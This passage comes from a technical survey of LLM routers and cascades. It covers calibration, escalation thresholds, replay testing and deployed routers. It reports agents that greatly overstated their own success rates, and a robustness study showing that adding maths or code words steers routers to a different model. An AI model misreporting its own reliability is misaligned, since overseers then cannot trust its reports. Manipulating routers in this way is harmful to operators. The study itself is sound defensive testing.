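The first two routers appeared to save money on recorded turns, but in live runs SR-KNN saved nothing and the fixed rules cost three times as much as Opus. Part of the discrepancy arises because the recorded test includes summaries and simple tool calls, which cheap models can usually handle. SR-KNN had also already seen its test examples. On the recorded SWE-bench turns alone, the fixed rules did show a heavy loss.

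However, the recorded test underestimated the rules' success rate. It counted 39 of 40 SWE-bench runs as failures because at least one turn had used too weak a model, yet the same rules solved 73 of 100 issues live. Agents can often recover from a poor turn, and the test didn't allow for that. Recorded data was still useful for training, since the router trained on it cost half as much as using Opus.

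*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a live run departs from its record. Runs were copied partway through, some copies were continued with the same model and others with a different one, and their actions were compared. After an early switch from a 14-billion- to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 8% of the recorded situations still applied, compared with 74% when the larger model continued. After a switch from the smaller model to the larger, 3% still applied, compared with 27% when the smaller model continued, so much of the divergence in this direction came from randomness in running the smaller model. These models solved at most 3% of the issues, too few to show whether tests on recorded runs would rank routers wrongly.

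SWE-Router largely avoids the problem because its strong model starts afresh, so that model's recorded run is a fair sample of what would happen live. A system that passes notes to the strong model needs live tests because the notes could change what the model does.

### Observing failure instead of predicting it

SWE-Router's value model still fits the definition of a self-knowledge predictor, since it estimates whether the cheap model will succeed. A failing test, by contrast, shows that the code is wrong, and it would fail the same way if a person had written the code. Test-based escalation can therefore work well with a model that has no self-knowledge.

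Agents' own estimates of success are unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. Seeing more of an attempt doesn't help a model that misjudges it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a model keep updating its estimated chance of success and hand over the task when the estimate drops, but acknowledges that a model can be confidently wrong.

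Tests work for code because running a program takes much less computation than writing it. Some mathematical answers can be checked similarly, by substituting a proposed solution into the equation. The question about the rodeo hall of fame has no such check. If a small model answers "Texas", the obvious way to verify the answer is to run the search that a retrieval gate was supposed to avoid.

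## Calibrating the score and setting the threshold

When a system has no easy way to check an answer, as with the rodeo question, it has to compare a score with a threshold. An engineer might choose 0.7 and read it as "at least 70% likely to be right". Many models are overconfident, so that reading is often wrong. Whether calibrating the score first improves decisions depends on how the engineer sets the threshold.

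### The same order, different decisions

The table shows ten invented questions. The correction lowers the scores but keeps them in the same order.

| Question | Raw score | Corrected score | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Right | Right |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | Right | Right |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.65 | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.60 | Right | Right |
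| 6 | 0.82 | 0.45 | Wrong | Right |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.35 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.25 | Right | Right |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Wrong | Wrong |

The small model is right half the time. Its raw scores average about 0.8 and its corrected scores average 0.5, but the AUROC is 0.84 either way.

Suppose the system can make only three calls to the large model. It escalates questions 8, 9 and 10 whether it uses the uncorrected or the corrected scores, and it gets six of the ten right either way, so the correction makes no difference when the call rate is fixed.

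Suppose the system escalates every question that scores below 0.7. It escalates two questions and gets six right with the raw scores, but escalates seven and gets eight right with the corrected scores. The improvement comes from the five extra calls, and a threshold of 0.91 on the raw scores would have produced the same result.

Calibration helps an engineer who sets the threshold as a probability, but it adds almost nothing if the engineer finds the best threshold by trying several on graded answers.

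### Corrections that change the order

*Temperature scaling* replaces each score p with p′, using a constant T fitted on marked answers:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1/T) ln(p / (1 − p))

With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases, and averages neighbouring groups whose accuracies are out of order. If four equal-sized groups of answers, from lowest to highest score, are 40%, 60%, 50% and 90% correct, their new scores are 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.90.

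The two middle groups now have the same score, so a threshold can no longer separate them. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) describes this problem at the top of the scale, where isotonic regression mapped high scores to exactly 1.0.

*UCCI* (2026) used isotonic regression to reduce a cascade's ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. The cascade met the chosen quality level at 31% lower cost than the large model alone. This doesn't show that calibration produced the saving, because a suitable threshold on the raw score should have saved about as much.

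Calibration can change how questions rank by score if different kinds of question get different corrections. Suppose a model's score of 0.8 on a legal question means a 50% chance of being right, while its score of 0.7 on a trivia question means 75%. Correcting each subject separately ranks the trivia question first. In *AutoRelAnnotator* (2026), a cascade that judged search advertisements was 88.5% accurate with a single isotonic correction and 89.1% accurate with a separate correction for each class. The separate corrections did not have the lowest overall ECE, so choosing by ECE would have led to slightly worse decisions.

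Calibration can also change the order of questions when a system compares two models' scores. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) ranked questions by the small model's confidence minus the large model's, and calibrating both improved its language-model cascades. However, this method normally requires calling the large model on every question.

### Replaying the same answers with calibrated scores

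*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested calibration by changing only the score. Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B answered each question without documents and again after one, two and three retrievals, stating their confidence each time. The passages came in a fixed order, with relevant ones mixed among plausible distractors.

Chhikara then replayed the saved answers through a gate. The gate returns an answer if confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieves more passages. If confidence is still too low after three retrievals, it withholds the answer, either abstaining or marking the question for escalation. Chhikara didn't carry out the escalations, so these questions count as unanswered.

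One replay used the raw confidence, and the other used the confidence after an isotonic correction, fitted separately for each model on 4,910 other questions that the model had answered without documents. The test used 1,852 questions from HotpotQA and 605 from MuSiQue. Each cell gives the raw result, then the calibrated one.

| Model and questions | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers | Overall accuracy | Retrievals per question |
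|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 100% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 83.1% | 42.1% → 46.3% | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| GPT-OSS, HotpotQA | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 70.7% → 78.7% | 0.44 → 1.43 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 79.9% | 60.9% → 75.9% | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| Mistral, MuSiQue | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | 15.9% → 3.3% | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS, MuSiQue | 91.4% → 36.0% | 49.9% → 80.3% | 45.6% → 28.9% | 1.16 → 2.59 |
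| Qwen, MuSiQue | 95.4% → 65.3% | 43.7% → 59.5% | 41.7% → 38.8% | 1.10 → 2.14 |

Calibration made the gate retrieve more and answer less. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose by 15.8 to 41.0 points in all six cases. Overall accuracy, which counts a withheld answer as wrong, rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA but fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue.

The gate corrects its scores with the same increasing function at every stage, so it returns the same answers as an uncalibrated gate with a higher threshold. The experiment therefore shows the effect of bringing a score of 0.7 closer to a 70% chance of being correct. It doesn't show that calibration helps the gate choose better questions to answer.

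On MuSiQue, Mistral answered 15.9% of the questions correctly and 83.8% incorrectly with raw confidence. With calibrated confidence, the figures were 3.3% and 4.0%. Ignoring its extra retrievals, the calibrated gate is better if a wrong answer does more than about a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Why the correction failed after three retrievals

Before any retrieval, the correction reduced Mistral's ECE from 44.2 to 2.5 percentage points. It still helped all three models after one and two retrievals, but after three it raised ECE from 15.4 to 23.0 points for Mistral, from 6.1 to 8.0 for GPT-OSS and from 12.8 to 14.6 for Qwen.

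When Mistral stated high confidence, it was right more often if it had read the documents. After three retrievals, it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on 93% of questions and was right on 79% of those. The correction lowered these scores to an average of 0.56, because Mistral had been much less reliable at that confidence without documents.

As a result, the calibrated gate answered only 7.3% of MuSiQue questions, although Mistral was right on 54.9% after three retrievals. The gate therefore withheld a right answer on at least 47.6% of the questions. A separate correction for each number of retrievals would probably have prevented much of this, but it would need graded answers from every stage.

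Chhikara also fitted each correction on both question sets together, and three quarters of those questions came from HotpotQA. On the harder MuSiQue questions, a corrected score of 0.7 still overstated the accuracy of two of the models. Mistral was right on 45.5% of the questions it answered there and Qwen on 59.5%.

### What confidence leaves out about the next search

Even a perfectly calibrated score for the current answer doesn't measure the value of another search, which depends on what the search will find. On HotpotQA, Mistral's accuracy was 66.6% after one retrieval, 66.4% after two and 83.0% after three. The other two models showed the same pattern.

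The arrangement of the passages explains this. A HotpotQA question normally has two relevant passages, and Chhikara's method put one in the first batch and the other in the third, leaving only distractors in the second. A calibrated score of 0.6 after the first retrieval could not have indicated that the second would be useless and the third valuable.

On average, a retrieval corrected a wrong answer 17.7% of the time and made a right one wrong 3.6% of the time. Always retrieving three times gave the highest overall accuracy in all six cases. Across both question sets combined, even always retrieving once beat the calibrated gate for Mistral and GPT-OSS, with fewer searches. But the fixed plan ensured that relevant passages would eventually arrive, which a live search engine can't guarantee.

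*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) separates the two quantities when it trains search agents. It scores a decision not to search by how reliable the model's conclusion already is, and a search by how much the retrieved passages raise that reliability. A search that adds nothing therefore scores close to zero, even if the answer was already reliable.

### Training a model to state its confidence

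Training the model itself can change the order of its scores, which a correction applied afterwards usually can't. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that learn by reinforcement learning to state their confidence. One common reward is

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.9 costs it 0.57 on average and stating 0.3 costs 0.21. But the model can learn this only if it sometimes states 0.3. In the three models that Wang and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, so training mostly shifted weight among a few high values.

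The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at each target value. The model learns its confidence from all the answers but its reasoning only from the right ones.

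The researchers then tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a cascade with the stronger Qwen3.7-Flash on 4,828 mathematics questions. For each version of the small model, they used half the questions to find the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the cascade would lose no more than 2% to errors the stronger model would have avoided. The table compares four reinforcement-learning methods with and without CalibSFT.

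| Method | AUROC | ECE | Questions sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO | 0.782 → 0.851 | 12.2% → 10.4% | 82.9% → 33.3% |
| CoCA | 0.807 → 0.856 | 20.0% → 18.5% | 98.7% → 51.2% |
| ReDoubt | 0.811 → 0.870 | 16.9% → 14.3% | 43.1% → 36.3% |
| RLCR | 0.824 → 0.863 | 14.5% → 8.6% | 45.9% → 39.2% |

With DCPO, the cascade made less than half as many calls, and its accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.6% for sending everything to the stronger model. This is good evidence that training for calibration can lead to better decisions. But ranking also improved, which probably accounts for most of the savings. DCPO and CoCA had the largest savings and the smallest improvements in ECE, while RLCR had by far the largest improvement in ECE and one of the smallest savings.

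Tied scores probably explain why DCPO and CoCA gained so much from CalibSFT. Without it, each sent the same share of questions to the stronger model at 1% tolerance as at 2%. That would happen if many answers had the same score, since a threshold must accept or reject all of them together. CalibSFT spread the scores out, so the threshold could accept some of those answers. At 1% tolerance, it lowered the share of questions DCPO sent to the stronger model only from 82.9% to 77.4%.

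The models had trained on mathematics, so the questions in this routing test were in-distribution. On eight sets of general questions, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning improved calibration, reducing ECE from 46.9% to 25.5%, but the scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Reinforcement learning after CalibSFT raised AUROC again, to 0.728 with DCPO.

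Wang and colleagues didn't test routing on the general questions, but they measured how many the models could answer with an error rate of at most 20%. Without CalibSFT, no threshold kept the error rate that low for any method. With it, the models could answer 17% to 23% of the questions, compared with 54.5% if their scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one. The researchers set these thresholds using graded answers to the general questions, so the test shows that the score transfers to some extent, but not that the threshold does.

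### Good calibration without a useful ranking

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) audits a system in which several copies of a model discuss a problem. In each round, every copy proposes an answer with a confidence score, and the most confident copy speaks next. The main test used GPT-OSS-120B on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems.

The model's confidence averaged 79%, but only 52% of its proposed answers were right. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 on held-out questions and left the AUROC at 0.72. A threshold of 0.7 on the raw scores kept 75% of the answers, and 59% of those were right. The same threshold on the corrected scores kept 14% of the answers, and 91% of those were right.

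Choosing the most confident copy gave a correct answer 49.7% of the time, barely better than the 49.0% for a random choice among the valid answers, while an oracle reached 54.9%. Jiang and colleagues also trained a predictor with an AUROC of 0.806, but choosing with it gave a correct answer only 49.9% of the time. Its most useful input was the round number, which can't help choose among copies in the same round because it is the same for all of them.

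In 20% of cases, the chosen copy also changed its answer when it responded, so its confidence had helped to select an answer that the system never used.

The same test with Google's Gemma 4 gave worse results. The most confident copy was right 39.9% of the time on biology questions and 36.2% on mathematics, compared with 45.5% and 47.4% for a randomly chosen copy. The AUROC on mathematics was 0.440, so higher confidence went with more errors. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE on mathematics to 0.001, lower than in any other test. It can't reverse the order of the scores, so it probably flattened them all to about the model's average accuracy, which would make them well calibrated but useless for choosing between copies.

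The escalation signal in *Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) had a similar defect. The paper used it to decide when to switch from an ordinary document search to a more expensive one based on a graph of facts. The signal estimated confidence from an answer's wording, such as hedging phrases and how many names and numbers it contained. Across 1,800 questions from four sets, its AUROC for predicting whether the graph search would give a better answer was 0.478.

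No order-preserving correction can make a signal like this useful, and reversing it would raise the AUROC only to 0.522. The best threshold Lathkar found in a simulation sent nearly every question to the graph search and gave an F1 of 0.458, slightly below the 0.472 from using that search every time.

Part of the problem was that the signal had opposite meanings on different questions. On 160 MuSiQue questions that needed three facts, the graph search was more likely to improve confident answers than unconfident ones. Hand-written rules that reversed the signal for some kinds of question lowered F1 from 0.385 to 0.368. A classifier trained on wording, agreement between sampled answers and features of the question reached an AUROC of 0.693, although its training questions came from the same four datasets as the test questions.

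### Choosing a threshold from costs

Choosing a threshold requires a sample of questions that both models have answered. In this example, a right answer is worth 10 cents and a wrong one does 30 cents of harm, so correcting a wrong answer is worth 40 cents. A call to the large model costs 8.3 cents, the price given earlier for a Claude Fable 5.2 answer with 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The table groups 1,000 invented questions by the small model's score.

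| Score | Questions | Small model right | Large model right | Net gain from escalating all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 380 | 388 | −$30.00 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 250 | 200 | 235 | −$6.75 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 150 | 90 | 135 | +$5.55 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 100 | 40 | 75 | +$5.70 |
| 0–0.3 | 100 | 15 | 30 | −$2.30 |

In the middle group, for instance, escalation adds 45 right answers, worth $18.00, and costs $12.45. A threshold of 0.7 escalates the last three groups and gains $8.95. A threshold of 0.9 would gain $2.20, and one of 0.5 would gain $3.40.

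Escalating the lowest-scoring group loses money because the large model can't answer most of those questions either. Escalating only questions that score between 0.3 and 0.7 would gain $11.25, and the system could decline the remaining low-scoring questions or search for documents. But the lowest-scoring group has only 100 questions, so the difference between the models has a standard error of about five percentage points, and the loss could be due to chance.

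The best threshold changes a lot with the costs. If wrong answers did no harm beyond the lost 10 cents, escalation wouldn't be worth the cost for any group. If the large model answered briefly, at 0.28 cents a call, escalation would be worth the cost for every group.

This method works equally well with uncalibrated scores, as long as the groups follow the same order. Calibration is useful when an engineer has no such table. If the large model is right 90% of the time regardless of the small model's score, the gain rule sets the threshold at 0.90 − 8.3/40 = 0.69. That calculation works only if a score of 0.69 means the small model has a 69% chance of being right.

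The system computes the score for every question, so the cost of doing so doesn't affect the threshold, but it can make the cascade more expensive than always using the large model. Pishehvar and colleagues show that if the score requires k answers from the small model and the call rate is r, the cascade is cheaper only when one large-model answer costs more than k/(1 − r) small-model answers. With ten samples and a call rate of 35%, the large model must cost over 15 times as much. Their large model was only about 12 times the size of their small one, so sampling ten answers would probably have cost more than it saved.

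### When the share of hard questions doubles

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions in the example are hard. The small model's results might divide as follows.

| Score | Easy questions: number / right | Hard questions: number / right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 390 / 373 | 10 / 7 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 220 / 182 | 30 / 18 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 110 / 74 | 40 / 16 |
| 0–0.5 | 80 / 39 | 120 / 16 |

The threshold of 0.7 escalates 190 of the 800 easy questions and 160 of the 200 hard ones, a call rate of 35%. If the share of hard questions doubles to 40%, the same threshold escalates 46% of all questions. An engineer can accept the extra calls or lower the threshold to keep the call rate at 35%.

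| | 20% hard | 40% hard, same threshold | 40% hard, same call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the large model | 350 | 462 | 350 |
| Cost of those calls | $29 | $38 | $29 |
| Small model's answers kept | 650 | 538 | 650 |
| Wrong answers among them | 70 | 71 | 123 |

Keeping the threshold raises the bill by about a third but hardly changes the number of the small model's errors that reach the reader. Keeping the call rate instead avoids the higher bill but lets through about 75% more of these errors. A fixed threshold limits errors here because most of the hard questions can be identified from their scores. It would not do so if the small model were equally confident on hard and easy questions.

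One can also try to correct the scores for the new mix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a correction for a change in the share of positive cases. For a small model whose accuracy changes from a to a′, it is

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(a′ / (1 − a′)) − ln(a / (1 − a))

In the example, the small model's accuracy falls from 72.5% to 61.5%, so the formula lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.71. But actual accuracy on answers scored 0.7 to 0.9 falls only from 80% to 77%. The formula assumes that right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores. Here the new errors come mostly from hard questions, which already had low scores, so the formula corrects too much.

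Marking some of the new questions is safer. The guide cites research in which as few as 50 marked examples restored most of the lost calibration. That may be enough to fit a correction with one parameter, such as temperature scaling, but splitting 50 examples into ten groups would leave only five in each.

For agents, the threshold can change the scores. *ReDAct* (2026) uses runs in which only the small model acts to set a threshold that meets a budget for calls to a large model. Once the large model takes over some steps, the small model continues from different situations, and its uncertainty scores shift. The paper suggests adjusting the threshold during a warm-up run with both models until the average number of calls matches the budget.

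A single threshold may also suit some kinds of question and not others. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), passing on the 20% to 30% of cases with the lowest confidence worked best for three kinds of error, but passing on cases at any tested rate made the results worse for a fourth kind. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each known population of questions, and a model answers only if its estimated risk of error is below that threshold. Unfamiliar questions get the stricter of two thresholds, one fitted on ordinary questions and the other on two datasets that stand in for unfamiliar ones. The limit on the system's error rate may still not hold if new questions are harder to judge than those in the two datasets.

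## Running and monitoring a router in deployment

A router in live use receives unfamiliar questions every day, and nobody checks most of the answers. The companies that run routers hold nearly all the evidence about how well the routers work. They publish mostly about cost and user satisfaction, and outside tests are rare.

### OpenAI's router for GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a set of models behind a router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model handled harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from live use, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

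Switching reveals only some of the router's mistakes. A user who gets a poor answer from the fast model may switch to the reasoning model, which marks the router's choice as a mistake, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch.

VentureBeat reported that a broken "autoswitcher" sent prompts to the wrong models in the first week after launch. According to The Decoder, some users found the routing opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. Users were also angry that OpenAI had removed popular older models without warning. OpenAI soon let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes.

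Over the following year, OpenAI gradually replaced automatic routing with manual controls. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI first ended automatic switching for users on the free and low-priced Go plans, on 11 December 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the Auto option into a settings menu for paying users, according to a copy of the release note in devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that Plus and Pro subscribers would get both quick and considered answers from the same model, with a slider to set how much it thinks. Free users got a "Think" button.

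By the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed an automatic setting for ChatGPT Business, but not for Plus and Pro users on the web. These changes leave more of the decision to the user, who knows how much the answer matters but usually not whether the model can get it right without extra thought. They don't prove that the router chose badly, because OpenAI had planned from the start to combine the fast and reasoning models.

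### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (30 September 2026) introduced a router for companies that send their language-model requests through Cloudflare's network. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) explains that a classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router had a success rate ten points lower than that of Claude Opus 5.5 and cost a third as much.

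That trade is worthwhile only if the savings exceed the value of the lost successes. If an average request to Opus costs three cents, the router saves two cents per request but loses an average of one success per ten requests. It therefore saves 20 cents for each success it loses, and a success on many coding tasks is worth far more than that.

The result also doesn't show how much the classifier contributed. Suppose the alternative to Opus is a single model that costs a tenth as much. Sending a random 26% of requests to Opus would also cut the cost to a third. If the cheap model's success rate is 25 points below that of Opus, random routing loses 18.5 points and the classifier is clearly useful. If the cheap model is only 12 points behind, random routing loses 8.9 points and does slightly better than the classifier.

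Stakes are an unusual input because they affect the harm from a wrong answer rather than the chance of one. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how a router can keep track of stakes over a long agent session. A message such as "yes, go ahead" looks trivial, even if it approves the deletion of a database. TrueFoundry, which sells a similar service, partly addresses this with a router that classifies every turn but never moves a conversation back to a cheaper class of model, so an easy message can't undo an earlier escalation.

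### Cursor's router

Cursor, a coding tool, launched its router on 22 July 2026 after training it on more than 600,000 live requests. O'Keefe and Volkov describe the router's two stages in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*. The first, Compass, predicts whether the user will be satisfied with the response, and sends simple turns to Grok, a cheap model. The second sorts the remaining turns by domain, task and other features, such as whether the work is mainly visual, and picks a model with a good record on that kind of work.

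The label for satisfaction comes from the user's next action. Moving on to another task counts as success, and correcting the agent counts as failure. Turns that Compass rated most likely to succeed were labeled successes 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those it rated least likely. So even among the lowest-rated turns, a different model could have turned at most 29% from failure to success. O'Keefe and Volkov describe the score as model-agnostic, so Compass estimates how hard a turn is in general, not what Grok in particular can do.

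In the second stage, a model becomes eligible for a kind of work only if Cursor is roughly 75% confident that it outperforms the cheap model. This requirement is loose, because a model that is no better than the cheap one has about a one-in-four chance of passing for any one kind of work. Over 40 kinds, it would pass for about ten by luck. Cursor limits the effect of these false passes by capping the average cost per turn and testing the resulting policies on separate data.

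Cursor then compared the router with single models in A/B tests, which assign live requests to different options. These tests are stronger evidence than a benchmark because they cover real work and real costs, including the cost of switching models mid-conversation, when the new model has to process text that the previous one had already cached. By August, according to O'Keefe and Volkov, the router's "Intelligence" mode satisfied users more than Claude Fable did, at 68% lower cost. Its "Balance" mode did better than Claude Opus 4.8 at 41% lower cost.

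These are Cursor's own figures. The company had added the newer Opus 5 to the router's pool but still compared Balance with Opus 4.8, so some of the improvement since launch may come from a better model. Opus 5 alone would be a fairer baseline.

The saving also depends on the unit of measurement. At launch, Cursor reported that Intelligence mode cost about 60% less than Fable. Per commit (a saved set of code changes), it cost $6.76, 47% less than Fable's $12.69. Developers may have needed more requests to finish a commit with the router, or used Fable for different work.

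Users can be satisfied with incorrect code, too. If a developer overlooks a bug and moves on, Cursor labels the response a success. Cursor also tracks how much of the generated code stays in use, which should catch some of these errors later, but its headline comparisons use satisfaction. According to Cursor's *Changelog*, the tool hides the chosen model by default. This stops a model's reputation from influencing users' reactions, but it also makes it harder for users to notice when routing caused a poor answer.

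### Savings against an estimated bill

LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many models, published figures from a customer with over 450 users. Lo's *51% Cost Savings Reported From a Live Production Deployment* reports that the customer saved $12,249 compared with an estimated $23,985 for sending everything to the flagship model. The requests were not rerun on the flagship to check that estimate, and it might have written longer answers or needed fewer attempts.

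LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports 272,876 requests, so the saving was about 4.5 cents per request. If a failed answer wastes five minutes of a developer's time, worth $5, one extra failure in every 111 requests would cancel the saving. A company therefore needs to be able to detect a fall in accuracy of less than one percentage point to be sure that routing saves money.

LiteLLM also checked quality on live traffic, and the router matched or beat the customer's current model on 88.1% of responses. The check covered only 143 turns, so the margin of error is about five points either way. The 88.1% figure also combines ties with wins, so it doesn't show whether quality rose or fell overall.

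LiteLLM's most informative test, the *Auto Routing Benchmark*, compared two routers with a shuffled control that spent the same amount but didn't match models to questions. Both routers saved about 58%. The router that grouped requests by meaning got 82 of 90 exact-match questions right and did significantly better than the control. The other, which scored complexity with fixed rules, got 71 right and was not significantly better than the control. Its savings came from using cheap models more often, which doesn't require a router.

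### An outside test of five routers

There is less evidence from researchers with no commercial interest in routers. Besides the test in which OpenRouter's automatic router was less accurate than GPT-5 alone, the main example is *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026). It tested three RouteLLM routers, which learn mainly from users' votes, and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models. One Bedrock router chose between two sizes of Llama 3, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

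The researchers collected easy questions that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one. A good router would send nearly all of these to the weak model. The table gives the share that went to the strong model. The last column covers ordinary writing requests from MT-Bench for comparison.

| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode problems | One-step arithmetic | Translation | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
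| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| RouteLLM, BERT | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93.8% | 45% |
| RouteLLM, language model | 92% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 55% |
| Bedrock, Llama | 32% | 24% | 70% | 65.3% | 75% |
| Bedrock, Claude | 30% | 7% | 64% | 79.5% | 70% |
| Random | 57% | 51% | 50% | 48.9% | 55% |

The RouteLLM routers apparently learned to send code and mathematics to a strong model, even one-step arithmetic. The commercial routers did much better on code. But they sent one-step arithmetic to the strong model more often than they sent programming problems to it, which is hard to explain if they were routing by difficulty.

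Two further checks support this reading. When Kassem and colleagues added words related to mathematics or code to other requests, such as writing and role-play, 98% of them on average switched from the weak model to the strong one. The added words changed little about the requests except their apparent topic. In a second check, on MT-Bench, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions sent to the strong model from 100% to 0%. All the mathematics questions must therefore have had scores within that narrow range, which left little room for a threshold to separate easy questions from hard ones.

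The open routers also sent most harmful requests to the weaker model, which had poorer safeguards.

The models in these tests are now old, and the simple code and arithmetic sets had only 50 questions each. The result for the RouteLLM routers is too extreme to be due to chance. Amazon may have changed its routers since the tests.

### Little evidence about transfer

Published results from live routers provide almost no evidence about how they handle unfamiliar kinds of question. Cursor's held-out test used turns from the same traffic as the training data, and its A/B results are averages, which could easily hide a loss on a rare kind of work. LiteLLM's production figures measure cost. Kassem and colleagues deliberately chose questions similar to the routers' training data, so the failure they found was on familiar kinds of question.

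A company with live traffic could measure transfer fairly easily with the held-out test described earlier, leaving out one programming language or one group of customers. A company that refits its router every week may care little about the result, because new kinds of question soon enter the training data. But refitting works only if the data show what the other model would have done.

### Why logs mislead

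A router's log normally contains one answer per question, from the model the router chose. Suppose a router keeps 700 of 1,000 questions on the small model and sends the other 300 to a larger one. The table shows two systems with identical logs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's accuracy on its 700 questions (in the log) | 90% | 90% |
| Large model's accuracy on its 300 questions (in the log) | 75% | 75% |
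| Small model's accuracy on the same 300 (not in the log) | 40% | 74% |
| Right answers gained by escalating | 105 | 3 |

Escalation helps a lot in system A and very little in system B. Someone comparing the two logged accuracies might even conclude that the small model is better, when it only received easier questions.

Retraining on such logs can make a mistake permanent. If a router sends all simple coding questions to the large model, the log will never contain the small model's answers to them, so the router cannot learn that the small model could have answered them correctly.

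Users' questions also drift, and the overall call rate may not show it. Suppose a company's helpdesk receives 800 billing questions and 200 technical ones, and the router escalates 25% of the billing questions and 75% of the technical ones, or 350 in all. A new product then raises the technical questions to 300, while billing questions fall to 700. The small model is wrong about the new product but confident, so the router now escalates only about 58% of technical questions. The total is still 350, so the change shows up only in the call rate by topic.

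Finally, companies replace the models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list four launches in about five weeks of autumn 2026: GPT-6 Sol and Luna for work and coding on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, GPT-6 for ordinary chat on 7 October and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A setting can have the same effect, because administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise can redirect the automatic router's reasoning requests to a smaller model. The router's record of what the original reasoning model gets right then no longer applies.

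### Sending a random share to both models

The remedy is to send a small random sample of questions to both models, whatever the router would choose. The user sees only the answer from the model the router chose, and the system saves the other for comparison. Each pair of answers adds one count to a cell in the table of right and wrong answers used earlier to measure the possible gain. Operators can also use the saved pairs to test any new threshold or router without calling the models again.

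The number of pairs needed depends on how often the models differ. Let g be the share of questions that only the large model gets right and h the share that only the small model gets right. With n pairs, the 95% margin of error on the gain from escalating everything is about

1.96 √((g + h − (g − h)²) / n)

In the earlier example, g was 0.19 and h was 0.04, a gain of 15 points. Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions a day and sends 2% of them to both models, which gives 200 pairs.

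| Margin of error | Pairs needed | Time for all traffic | Time for a topic with 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 80 | Under a day | 8 days |
| ±5 points | 319 | 2 days | 32 days |
| ±3 points | 886 | 5 days | 89 days |

Sampling 2% of questions across all topics gives enough data for the whole system, but takes much too long for a small topic. An engineer can sample 20% of that topic's questions, which gives 100 pairs a day and a margin of three points in nine days. The engineer must then give those questions less weight in the overall average, because they are overrepresented in the sample.

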